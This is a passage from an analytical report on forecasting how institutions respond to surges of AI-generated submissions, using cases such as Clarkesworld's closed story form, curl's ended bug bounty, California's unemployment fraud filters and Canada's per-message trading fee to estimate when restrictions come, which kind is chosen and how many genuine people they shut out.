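Washington State's surge was much slower. Washington House Democrats cited an audit that found that requests rose 36% between 2011 and 2015, about 8% a year. At that rate, the same slack would last more than five years. Some of the requests came from bots, which can send hundreds in an hour, according to Kent Reporter's *Legislature shines spotlight on public records requests, costs*. Under the remedy described in Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2017), an agency can refuse multiple automated requests sent by one source within 24 hours if they interfere excessively with its other essential work.

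The calculations below exclude the Regulations.gov row because mass mailings to US agencies predate the site, and its counts don't show a single point where the surge began.

### Counting the cases that are still open

Three of the remaining ten cases are censored, meaning that observation ended before any restriction was adopted. Averaging only the seven finished lags would leave out the institutions that have been slow, and counting the three open cases as permanent refusals would rule out any later restriction. A survival table, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both mistakes. For each year after the surge, it records how many unrestricted cases remained under observation and how many of them then met a restriction. A case that leaves observation partway through a year counts as half a case for that year.

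| Year after the surge | Unrestricted at the start | Restricted that year | Observation ended that year | Chance of restriction | Still unrestricted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 ÷ 9 = 44% | 56% |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% | 56% × 0.75 = 42% |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% | 42% × 0.60 = 25% |

The estimated chance of a restriction within three years is therefore 75%. Counting the open cases as refusals would give 60% (6 in 10), and dropping them would give 86% (6 in 7). Only robocalls remain after the third year, and one case is too few for an estimate.

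Changing the date when a single surge began can shift these figures a lot. The arXiv surge may have begun well before 2025. If that puts arXiv's restriction in the third year instead of the first, the chance of a restriction within the first year falls from 44% to 33%. If the H-1B surge began in 2022, the chance of a restriction within two years rises from 58% to 72%. The table's percentages are therefore uncertain by at least 15 points either way.

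The bias towards reported cases is probably larger still. Seven of these ten surges ended in a restriction, compared with 14 of the 84 that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and most of the ten are on the list because people remember what happened to them. The odds correction for missing cases can be used here too, starting from the 44% for the first year, which is odds of 4 to 5. If a restricted surge was twice as likely as an unrestricted one to reach the list, the odds fall to 2 to 5, or 29%. If it was four times as likely, they fall to 1 to 5, or 17%.

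### Why some institutions act within weeks

The short lags all came from bodies that could change their own terms without asking anyone. The White House, *Clarkesworld*, arXiv and mail server operators all acted within about a year. None of the other six was observed to do so. Email had both a quick and a slow response, since operators were sharing blocklists by 1997 but the US federal spam law took effect only in 2004. Schmitz and colleagues give another example of a quick response from Japan, where authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation by IP address with little lead time.

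These four institutions also had no legal duty to examine everything they received, so we can't tell from ten cases whether freedom to act or the absence of that duty matters more. Discretion also has limits, as Naito's account of the US patent office illustrates. The office adopted a cap on claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

A response that needs legislation is not always slow. In Washington State the bill had its first committee hearing on 10 February 2017, and both chambers had passed it by 17 April. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2017) lists three floor votes, none with more than 22 votes against. The law took effect 163 days after the hearing. In Australia the government had a bill and a majority in one chamber, but the bill failed. A legislature that agrees can move as fast as an agency, so a forecaster should spend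 more effort on counting votes than on estimating the length of the procedure.

The H-1B case needed no new law but still took almost three years. Formal rulemaking took only 19 weeks. For the 31 months before that, DHS relied on certifications and investigations. In 2019 it had told commenters that it had no authority to place quotas on employers or workers beyond those Congress had authorised. The 2024 rule relied on the same statutes as the original form and set no quota, because employers could still register anyone and the rule changed only how USCIS drew the names. Part of the delay came from finding a remedy that existing law allowed. The annual lottery added to the delay, because a rule that misses one spring has no effect until the next.

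Institutions seem to respond only once they can see the change, but seeing it does little by itself to bring a response. Editors at *Clarkesworld* saw the change at once because they read the stories. Washington's agencies got a statewide count only with the 2016 audit, and the bill followed within about a year. But most Americans with a telephone knew about robocalls for years before carriers could block them, and Japan's patent applications nearly tripled in a month, yet no limit had been reported by August.

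Splitting the ten cases by who can act is therefore better than using the pooled 44%, which describes neither group. In all four cases where the institution could change its own terms, it acted within a year of the surge. Four cases are too few to justify a forecast of 100%, and a common safeguard is to add one imagined case of each outcome. That gives 5 in 6, or odds of 5 to 1, and halving the odds to correct for the bias towards reported cases gives 71%. Among institutions that need a formal rule or a law, none of the four with a full year of observation acted in that year. The same steps give 1 in 6, then odds of 1 to 10 after halving, or 9%.

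A separate survival table for the slower group's six cases gives a 25% chance of a restriction in the second year and, where there is still none, a 40% chance in the third. That means 1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 55% had a restriction by the end of the third year, and halving the odds lowers this to 38%. A question about a legislature should start near 9% if it closes one year after a surge, and about four times higher if it closes after three years.

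## Predicting which restriction an institution will choose

An institution that seems likely to act within a year might charge a fee, ban some senders or buy software to sort its mail. Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into four groups: friction and smaller benefits, which reduce demand, and redesign and AI processing, which increase capacity. The table follows their account, except that the speed of single-step AI tools and the durability of redesign are this report's judgements.

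| Response | Examples | Speed | Legal needs | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, rate limits, in-person appointments, closed online channels | Fast | Often few, but many countries ban fees for welfare applications | Mixed, since captchas no longer reliably keep software out |
| Reduce the expected benefit | Smaller payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Slow for public bodies | Usually a decision by legislators | High, because it works however capable AI agents become |
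| Redesign the service | Structured forms with identity verification, payments made without an application | Years for large changes | Often new law and agreement between agencies | High |
| Process with AI | Triage, drafted replies, automatic handling of routine cases | Fast for one step, slow for a whole service | Limits on automated decisions | Improves as models improve |

Legislators may have to cut benefits even if the office can handle the extra paperwork. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past, so a rise in claims would push spending over budget.

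The groups overlap. Schmitz and colleagues list identity verification under both friction and redesign. A Dutch reform stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on some kinds of objection to municipal tax valuations. Schmitz and colleagues classify this as friction, but it worked by removing the firms' payoff.

### What governments did in the 84 cases

In the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments added friction in 14 (17%), redesigned something in 13 (15%) and introduced AI tools in 21 (25%). The paper gives no count for reduced benefits. Governments responded explicitly in 47 cases (56%). The three counts add up to 48, and some governments only issued guidance, much as the ICO has done for UK records offices, so several governments probably did more than one thing.

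The redesigns were all small. One was a South Korean service for checking that a court case number is genuine. Most of the AI tools handled a single step, such as analysing the sentiment of comments on local plans in the UK or helping to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil.

The Brazilian tool screens submissions, so it counts as a restriction even though the paper classifies it as AI processing. The 14 friction cases therefore understate how many governments restricted submissions. If five of the 21 AI tools screened submissions in cases without friction, the share of cases with a restriction would be 19 of 84, or 23%, instead of 17%. Forecasters should check whether a question about "any restriction" would count such a tool.

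Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any response succeeded. Their counts can help predict what a government will try, but they are little help in predicting whether it will need a second response.

### Four questions about the institution

The counts combine courts, benefit offices and consultations in 11 countries, so they are a weak guide to what any one institution will do. Four questions help narrow down which restriction it is likely to choose.

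1. May the institution refuse submissions? An editor can reject a story after one sentence, but a court has to decide a claim. If the institution must answer, closure and bans are unlikely without a change in the law, and the likely responses are AI tools, extra staff and longer queues.
2. Does it control the channel? People who run their own online form can pause it or add a captcha within a day. People who rely on another company's platform can use only the settings it offers.
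3. Does it already know who is submitting? Bans and rate limits work only if staff can recognise a returning sender. Caps on grant applications and academic papers are practical partly because applicants give their names. Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory digital identity systems, which would make a cap per person easier there. Elsewhere an identity check may have to come first.
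4. Does it pay for successful submissions? If the payment attracts the surge, cutting it is an obvious remedy, unless paying people is the institution's purpose.

These questions identify the available measures. The people in charge may still reject one, and they often say so in public, so a forecaster should also read their statements.

### Clarkesworld, 2023

The magazine *Clarkesworld* accepts stories from anyone and pays 12 cents a word. Its editor, Neil Clarke, can refuse any story and controls the submission form. Such forms usually ask for little more than a name and email address, so a banned sender can easily return under another name. The magazine exists to publish and pay writers, so cutting the pay would defeat its purpose. The four answers therefore suggest that Clarke would quickly close or filter submissions, with bans as a partial remedy.

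Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* collects statements by Neil Clarke, Clarkesworld's editor. For years he had dealt with about ten plagiarised stories a month. In January 2023 he rejected 100 submissions and banned their senders, and in the first three weeks of February he banned more than 500 people. Many of them had seen online advice about making easy money with ChatGPT.

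That month, Clarke (2023) wrote in *A Concerning Trend* that editors could open for short periods, invite only known authors, block people who hide their location, or ban whole regions. He worried that such barriers would shut out new and international writers. On 20 February, after more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, he closed the form. He told Kotaku that he decided "in the spur of the moment".

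Total submissions had so far risen by only about 60%. Black Gate quotes a *New York Times* interview in which Clarke counted 700 genuine and 500 machine-written stories in the first 20 days of the month. That is 60 a day, compared with about 37 a day in a normal month of about 1,100 submissions. Genuine stories were arriving at their normal pace, so nearly all of the extra work came from people he wanted to keep out.

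Clarke rejected a submission fee, although one might have worked. Burke (2024), in *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers*, reports that many literary magazines charge around $3, that others accept only paper submissions, and that both groups had generally escaped the flood. Clarke feared credit card fraud and said that science fiction writers expect money to flow towards the author, so many would leave even if he waived the fee for them. A forecast based only on cost and ease of use would have overestimated the chance of a fee.

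He reopened in mid-March 2023, less than four weeks after closing. By then he had built a filter, and he keeps its workings secret so that senders can't evade it. It moves suspicious stories to the end of the queue, where he still reads them because the filter makes mistakes. By late 2024 he had banned thousands of people, according to Burke.

*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number of stories that Clarke suspected of AI use, but not strongly enough to ban the sender, rose by the same amount, so these stories account for essentially all of the growth. The closure gave Clarke time to build a system he could run indefinitely, but it did not reduce the number of people sending AI-written work.

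### curl, 2026

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its small team of maintainers relies on outsiders to report security flaws, and from 2019 it paid for valid reports. During 2025 a growing number of AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist.

The team had no legal duty to accept reports. It received them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where it could pause submissions and ban accounts. It paid for successful reports and, unlike a magazine, could stop paying without giving up its purpose. These facts suggest it would end the payments first.

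On 26 January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that bounty payments would stop at the end of the month. The team also moved its reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and received only eight in the following month, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. Stenberg complained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports or label the AI-written ones. The team therefore returned to HackerOne, and new reports began arriving immediately. Because the payment and the platform changed at the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the low number of reports that month.

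By April the false reports had nearly stopped, but the total number of reports had grown. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. In *The pressure* (2026), published in late May, he wrote that the volume was four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day.

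Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent nonsense for money, although better AI models could also explain the improvement. It clearly did not limit the total number of submissions for long. People still had a reason to submit, since curl's policy is to credit those who find flaws, and AI had made finding them much easier. This weakens the table's claim that reducing the benefit is durable. Removing one reward helps only if the remaining rewards are worth less than the effort, and the effort was still falling.

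Reports of real flaws are also harder to turn away than false ones. The curl maintainers next stopped taking most reports temporarily, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). From 1 July to 3 August they accepted reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg recalled in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that one report reached his private email during the break and he ignored it.

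Organisations that assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, must answer some critical reports within 72 hours. curl is one of them, and Stenberg had decided to ignore the rule during the break. No such report arrived, so nobody had to enforce the rule. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a duty to answer exists, who enforces it, and how quickly.

On 26 October the team began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub, so that volunteers could help. In recent years more than 90% of submissions had been below high severity. The team had discussed dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but someone else could then have issued the CVE numbers on appeal, so it raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability instead.

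An early test came on 5 November, when a scanning service that the maintainers had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent them 45 reports in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, also by Stenberg, reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The higher threshold removed only part of the work, because the team does not have to write a security advisory for an ordinary bug but someone still has to fix it.

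### A public body that must answer

An Australian federal agency that receives a surge of FOI requests has far fewer options. The table compares it with the two private gatekeepers when each first acted.

| Question | *Clarkesworld*, February 2023 | curl, January 2026 | Australian agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it refuse submissions? | Yes | Yes, but ignoring real flaws would harm users | Only on grounds set by law |
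| Does it control the channel? | Yes | Within HackerOne's settings | Only in part, since people can use an outside website |
| Does it know who is submitting? | Little more than a name and email address | By account | Not always, since people may apply anonymously |
| Does it pay for successes? | Yes, and must | Yes, but can stop | No |
| First major measure | Closed the form | Ended payments | No restriction of its own, and the government proposed a fee |

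The agency can hire staff, use software to sort requests or answer more slowly. It can't reduce what requesters gain, because they want the documents themselves. A fee needs a change in federal law, so whether the agency will start using an AI tool has little to do with whether the law will require a fee. A forecast of the fee should start from the 9% estimated for a legislature's first year.

Other public bodies have more freedom. The Japanese authorities were able to block IP addresses because they controlled the consultation website. In Germany and Japan, officials also dismissed consultation responses in batches, according to Schmitz and colleagues. They could do this because they had to consider comments but did not have to answer each one.

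### Whether the fastest measure comes first

Schmitz and colleagues argue that governments may default to friction because no other response is available quickly enough once a surge has begun. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee, but redesigning a service takes years. Clarke's decision fits this pattern, since he could close the form alone in a morning, and so does the White House's decision to raise its petition threshold within weeks.

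But the 84 cases don't fit it well. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of them and friction in 14, so in at least seven cases they adopted a tool without adding friction. The paper doesn't give the order when governments did both. A sorting tool that handles only one step is also quick to introduce, and it usually turns nobody away, so officials avoid an argument about who loses access.

Other episodes also don't fit the pattern. DHS changed the H-1B lottery in 2024, a year before the higher registration fee applied. The curl team could have paused its form in January 2026, but it ended payments first and didn't pause the form until July. Both measures were quick to adopt, but ending payments still let honest reporters submit reports.

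These cases suggest a better rule. An institution usually starts with a measure that the person in charge can adopt alone and that does the least damage to the institution's purpose. At a private organisation that measure is often added friction, while at a public body that must answer submissions it is more often a sorting tool.

The counts give a rough starting point for public bodies. If a government adopts either an AI tool or friction, the chance that it adopts a tool is 21 ÷ 35 = 60%. Friction may be twice as likely to make the news, which would raise the odds of a tool from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. A forecast for a body that must answer should start between 60% and 75%, and move lower if the body controls its own channel.

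Closures by private gatekeepers can be short, so a form is much more likely to close at some time in 2027 than to be closed on 31 December, and a forecasting question should be read with that difference in mind. Both *Clarkesworld* and curl reopened within five weeks. Adding one imagined case of each outcome, as with the lags, gives a 75% chance that a similar closure ends within two months. If the chance of a single month-long closure during the year is 30%, and it is equally likely to fall in any month, the chance that the form is closed on 31 December is about 2.5%.

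## Estimating who is shut out by mistake

*Clarkesworld* kept its submission form closed for a little over three weeks in 2023. At about 35 genuine stories a day, the closure turned away or delayed roughly 800 of them.

Those stories are an example of collateral exclusion, in which a restriction aimed at others keeps out legitimate people or submissions. To forecast it, people need to estimate the share of genuine submissions that would otherwise have arrived but are kept out by the restriction. An estimate should state the period it covers, because Clarke's closure had a rate of 100% while it lasted but about 6% over the whole year. A submission is genuine if a real person or organisation has a matter that the institution exists to handle, even if a chatbot wrote the text. The exception is when the institution wants the writing itself, as a magazine does.

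The divisor includes people who gave up before sending anything. Published figures tend to be too low mainly because these people leave no record.

### How an accurate filter rejects thousands

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of genuine submissions and catches 90% of fake ones.

| Genuine submissions | Fake submissions | Genuine ones blocked | Fake ones blocked | Genuine share of everything blocked |
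|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |

The exclusion rate is 2% in every row. At the small office, staff can reread all 110 blocked submissions in about 18 hours, at ten minutes each, and recover the 20 genuine ones. With 100 times the volume, rereading takes more than 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's work. An office that bought a filter because it was short of staff probably won't reread them. The last row has the same filter but far fewer fakes, so more than two-thirds of the submissions it blocks are genuine.

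In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, hired a consultant to run a filter like this on nearly 10 million claims made during the pandemic, looking for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million claims, and EDD stopped paying them without warning. More than half, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the state legislature's advisers at the Legislative Analyst's Office.

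If the other 500,000 flagged claims were all fraudulent and every unflagged claim was genuine, the filter wrongly stopped 600,000 of about 9.5 million genuine claims, or 6%. If all the flagged claims were genuine, the figure would be 11%. Any fraud the consultant missed would raise both figures slightly. The error rate also depended on how strict EDD chose to be. Its director, Nancy Farias, told CalMatters that the department had set its fraud filters "on the high end" after taking advice from other states.

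The same department got a very different result when it suspended tens of thousands of medical providers' accounts over suspected disability insurance fraud. Only about 1,100 providers, or 3%, later proved their identity, according to EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates*. Some genuine providers may not have bothered to do so, but that can't explain much of a gap as wide as 3% to 55%. Most of the suspended accounts were probably fake, so there were few genuine providers to shut out by mistake.

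### Whether a burden screens out the right people

One argument for fees and paperwork over filters is that people decide for themselves whether to go ahead. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argues that even a pointless burden, which it calls an ordeal, can improve a benefit programme. In its example, a benefit is worth 100 utiles, or units of wellbeing, to one eligible person and 10 to another. If qualifying takes 11 utiles from each of them, the first still applies and ends up 89 ahead, while the second stays away. The government can then spend the saving on people in greater need, but the first person loses 11 utiles that nobody gains.

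As Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the argument holds only if the burden is much heavier for impostors than for the people the programme is meant for. They suggest that requiring menial work might meet this condition, because someone with a hidden job gives up much more to do it than someone with few alternatives.

A complicated form can do the opposite. Suppose the person with the 100-utile need reads poorly, so the form is a burden of 105 utiles for them but only 2 for the other person. Then only the person with the smaller need applies. In the appendix to a study of US disability benefits, Deshpande and Li show that the 1982 model gives this reversed result when applying takes mental effort instead of time.

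The best evidence in favour of burdens comes from *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016), which reports a randomised experiment across villages in an Indonesian cash transfer programme. In some villages, survey workers visited households and enrolled anyone who passed an asset test. In the others, people had to apply first and then take the same test. Beneficiaries were much poorer in the villages that required applications.

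According to a 2012 draft summarised by the economics blog Roving Bandit (2012), beneficiaries' consumption per person was 13% lower where people had to apply, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. The added burden therefore reduced exclusion, presumably because the home visits had been missing many of the poorest. But making people travel further to apply brought no additional improvement.

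The evidence from the United States points the other way. The Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply for disability benefits, and many of them have closed. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used the agency's records on closing dates, waiting times and applicants' ZIP codes to study the areas around closed offices. Applications there fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, and both declines lasted.

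If 100 people used to apply and 50 succeeded, 90 now apply and 42 succeed. The ten who dropped out would have included eight successes, a rate of 80% against the usual 50%. Whatever the original success rate, the people who stayed away were 1.6 times as likely to qualify as the average applicant. The study's 2017 draft reported falls of 11% in applications and 13% in successes, which would make them only 1.2 times as likely, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Some of the lost successes may also be people who still applied, but without help, and failed, and they count as excluded too.

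The closures had the largest effect on people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey. A forecaster should therefore check where people will go when a restriction blocks their usual route. If a new login sends thousands to an already busy phone line, crowding on that line may exclude more people than the login does.

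The two studies are fairly consistent if the effect of a burden depends on how hard it already was to apply. The Indonesian villages went from no effort to a little, and a further increase had no effect. Applying for US disability benefits was already hard, and losing the office took away help that the least educated applicants needed most. Channels that AI has made almost effortless look more like the Indonesian starting point, which supports adding a small burden. But an AI agent can fill in a longer form with almost no effort from its user, so a longer form would sort people by whether they have an agent. The Indonesian result should carry over best to tasks that software can't do for people, such as turning up in person, but those are hard for anyone who is ill or lives far away.

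### Canada's charge per market message

A tiny charge on each submission looks safer, since ordinary people send too few to notice it. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which supervised share trading, introduced one on 1 April 2012. It had billed firms only for their trading volume, and it began also billing them for each message they sent to an exchange, including orders, changes and cancellations. IIROC expected about 85% of firms to pay less under the new model.

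*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compares trading in the shares of 248 large Canadian companies in March and April 2012, before and after a per-message charge began. Of the 3,516 trader accounts, 94 had been sending 84% of the messages, and they cut back by about 31%. The charge was about $0.00022 a message, or $55 a day for one of these accounts at its usual 250,000 messages. Each firm's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent, so nobody knew the price in advance, and the researchers think this uncertainty made the response so large.

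These accounts mostly sent standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and they supplied the offer in about 48% of all transactions. When traders update an offer less often, it is more likely to be out of date when someone accepts it, so they protect themselves by asking for a better price. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened by 9% across the market.

The 2013 paper found that private investors did not pay significantly more when they bought or sold immediately, but they lost money on their own standing offers, and their overall returns within the day fell. According to *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018), a later version of the paper found that private investors' costs on immediate trades rose by 0.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 90 cents on a $10,000 trade.

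Korajczyk and Murphy studied 1.2 million trades by large institutions under the same charge. Trades below about $2 million became more expensive and larger ones became cheaper, partly because fast traders could adjust their prices less freely while a big order was going through. The charge therefore helped some of the largest traders at the expense of smaller ones.

The evidence is limited because the charge applied to the whole country at once and the 2013 paper covers only two months. Malinova and colleagues controlled for market volatility, and they report that another team found the same widening on a smaller exchange over 19 months.

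Private investors lost out because they relied on the heavy senders. Few of them paid the charge directly, so a count of who paid it would have missed them. Some heavy senders of public submissions, such as a legal aid group that files hundreds of claims or a website that passes on the public's records requests, also work for other people. A forecaster estimating whom a fee would shut out should look for these intermediaries and count the people they serve.

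### Identity checks for unemployment benefits

The claimants whose payments EDD froze had to prove who they were, mostly through ID.me, a company that verifies identity online. By 18 February 2021 about 409,000 of the 1.1 million had done so, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 71,000 had given up or failed, and 454,000 had never opened the email. The count of legitimate claims later rose to 600,000, so a forecaster who used the February figure would have put the legitimate share at 37% instead of 55%. Claimants who did verify their identity went without payments for several weeks.

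An older check, which required claimants to send in documents, did more damage. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because it had not received or processed the documents it had asked for, mostly proof of identity. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail at the time, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% of them won.

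About 156,000 people won those appeals, so at least 5% of the 3.4 million were shut out by mistake. Applying the 78% to everyone would give 2.7 million, which is too high if people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. The office estimates that EDD improperly denied about one million workers during the pandemic. If all of them were among the 3.4 million, the rate would be 29%, which is a reasonable central guess.

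The figures for fraud are less reliable. EDD estimated that about $20 billion went to fraud during the pandemic, including $18.7 billion from temporary federal programmes that lacked the usual safeguards. The other $1.3 billion came from the state's own programme, but EDD counted people as fraudsters if they did not answer its request to confirm their identity. Many had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks actual fraud in the state programme may be as low as $100 million.

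These estimates also leave out fraud that checks prevented. The December 2020 freeze stopped at most 500,000 fraudulent claims, so it froze at least 1.2 genuine claims for each fraudulent one. Taylor (2024), testifying to Congress for ID.me, which sells these checks to governments, acknowledged significant debate about how much fraud there was. In August 2024 the Department of Labor (2024) was still studying whether its national identity checks worked and whether they treated people fairly.

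A team that the governor appointed in 2020 concluded that EDD's anti-fraud measures delayed everyone's payments and did not prevent fraud. It still recommended buying identity software, because staff were checking far more claims by hand than they could handle. EDD stopped taking new claims for two weeks while it installed ID.me, and the pause held up at least 136,000 people. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *1.57 million claims unresolved* (2020) reports that the tool was supposed to verify 91% of claims automatically, up from 60%. Even at 91%, some 12,000 of those 136,000 claims would have had to be verified another way. A check that replaces a slower one can reduce exclusion, so the estimate should compare the new measure with what it replaces.

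Small mismatches cause many of the failures. EDD's older system could delay a claim because someone gave a middle initial when their driving licence showed the full name. *Expired driver's license costs CA woman EDD benefits, despite statewide renewal exemption* (Koury, 2021) describes an elderly woman who lost her benefits because her licence had expired, although the state had excused older drivers from renewing. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General has warned that facial recognition checks may not give everyone equal access. According to NELP's *ID Verification*, Arkansas and Hawaii also use the federal Login.gov service and the postal service, so a failed online check need not end the claim.

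The online checks have improved. EDD (2026) reports that more than 80% of customers using its current tool finish within seconds. The remaining customers, fewer than 20%, need longer or another route, and they are the group to follow when estimating how many give up.

### Whom each restriction tends to exclude

Institutions can usually apply four restrictions to an open channel. The table lists the groups that each one is likely to shut out by mistake. The list is partly a judgement, because only some of these groups were measured in the episodes above.

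| Restriction | Genuine people it tends to exclude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Groups that file for many people, anyone with several real problems, and people who share an account or connection | None measured here |
| Fee | People with little money or no bank card, people whose matter is worth only slightly more than the effort, and people who rely on a heavy sender | Canada, for people who rely on heavy senders |
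| Identity check | People with expired or mismatched documents, people who miss the email, and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous | California |
| Automated filter | People whose details or writing look unusual | California, with an error rate of about 6% to 11% |

In the invented records office, the $25 fee turned away 300 of 400 people with real questions, an exclusion rate of 75%. The limit of two requests a year refused no requests if everyone sent one, but 280 if ten people had sent 300. Those 280 count as collateral exclusion only if they were genuine, which is possible because a group's account may well have held requests from many people.

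A person who fails an identity check usually knows it and can try again, but a filter may discard a message without telling the sender, as spam filters do. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reports that states receiving hundreds of obvious bot applications a day asked whether they owed the bots a formal decision that could be appealed. If a state skips the decision, it saves work, but a real person it mistakes for a bot has nothing to appeal.

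### Estimating the rate before a measure exists

A forecaster can make a rough estimate in five steps.

1. Choose a period and estimate how many genuine submissions would arrive without the restriction. Reading a random sample of recent ones by hand is the most direct way.
2. List the points at which someone could drop out. For an identity check, people may not start, may fail the automatic check, or may abandon the alternative route.
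3. Test the measure on old submissions where possible. A filter for AI-written text can run on submissions from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly everything it flags will be an error. The result is a minimum, because many genuine people now draft with chatbots.
4. Fill the remaining gaps with rates from the closest past cases, and use a range.
5. Subtract the people whom the existing procedure already excludes. In most years between 5% and 10% of Californians who apply for unemployment benefits win on appeal after EDD has denied them, so a new check there does not start from zero.

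Suppose the invented records office plans an online identity check and would otherwise receive 400 genuine requests a year. The low estimate of the share of people who would never start a request is zero, and the high estimate is 10%, taken from the fall in disability applications after office closures. That comparison could err either way, because closing an office is a much bigger obstacle than an online check, but a disability payment is worth far more than a town document.

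For people who start verification but fail to finish, California's February 2021 count gives a high estimate of 15%. Of the 480,000 people who had either verified or dropped out, 71,000 had dropped out. Some of those 71,000 were fraudsters, so a low estimate might be 5%.

| Estimate | Never start | Start but fail | Excluded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 5% of 400 = 20 | 20 | 5% |
| High | 10% of 400 = 40 | 15% of 360 = 54 | 94 | 24% |

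The midpoint is about 14%, and the range is wide because neither source covers a records office. The office currently has no identity check, so there is no baseline to subtract. If it kept a paper form for people who could not verify online, and staff processed those forms, the estimate should move towards the low end.

Several things suggest that an estimate, or an official figure behind it, is too low:

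- It counts only people who complained or appealed. In California about 6% of the people whom EDD disqualified over documents appealed.
- It treats silence as proof of fraud, as EDD did with people who never replied.
- It comes from the first weeks. California's count of legitimate claims among those it froze rose by almost half after February 2021.
- It leaves out refusals on procedural grounds. EDD told legislators that it had denied or disqualified 705,000 claims, because it did not count the 3.4 million it had rejected over missing documents.
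- It rests on a pass rate from the company that sells the check, or on a pass rate that covers only people who started.

Once a restriction is in force, the success rate of the remaining submissions is a useful check, because it should rise if the restriction mainly removes junk. Around the Social Security offices that closed, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the success rate fell by about 7%. A records office could track the share of requests that lead it to release a document, and a fall after a new restriction would be a reason to raise the estimate of how many people are shut out by mistake.

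## Projecting how each side adapts

The estimate for the records office assumes that requesters facing an identity check either pass it or give up. Some will look for a way around it, and the office may then add a cap or a fee. This sequence, in which submitters adapt to a restriction and the institution adds another, is called escalation. Email spam has a thirty-year record of escalation and has reached a more stable state than robocalls (automated phone calls that play a recorded message).

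### Email spam since 1994

In 1994 the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel posted an advertisement about the US green card lottery to more than 5,500 boards on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology), Rebecca Coyne treats this as the internet's first major spam event. A year later the US government privatised NSFNET, a publicly funded research network at the core of the internet, and lifted its ban on commercial traffic. Bulk email spread soon afterwards.

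Mail server operators responded first. By 1997 they were sharing blocklists, which let a server refuse mail from any machine that others had caught sending spam. Spammers then began to send through other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton (2004) report in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* that on a typical day in June 2004, one blocklist had 2.6 million entries for badly configured machines that strangers could route traffic through.

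Programmers also began filtering messages by their content. Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) gives a prominent place to Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam". Graham's filter counted how often each word appeared in a person's spam and in their wanted mail, then combined the counts into a probability that a new message was spam. Spammers changed their wording, and the filters learned the new wording.

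By 2003, 36 US states had also passed anti-spam laws, and California and Delaware had banned commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 overrode most of these laws. It let companies email anyone until that person opted out, and it made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the main enforcer without giving it extra money. Coyne cites a security company's finding that 97% of spam broke the new law in 2004. Meanwhile, the internet provider AOL saw a 10% rise in spam from overseas.

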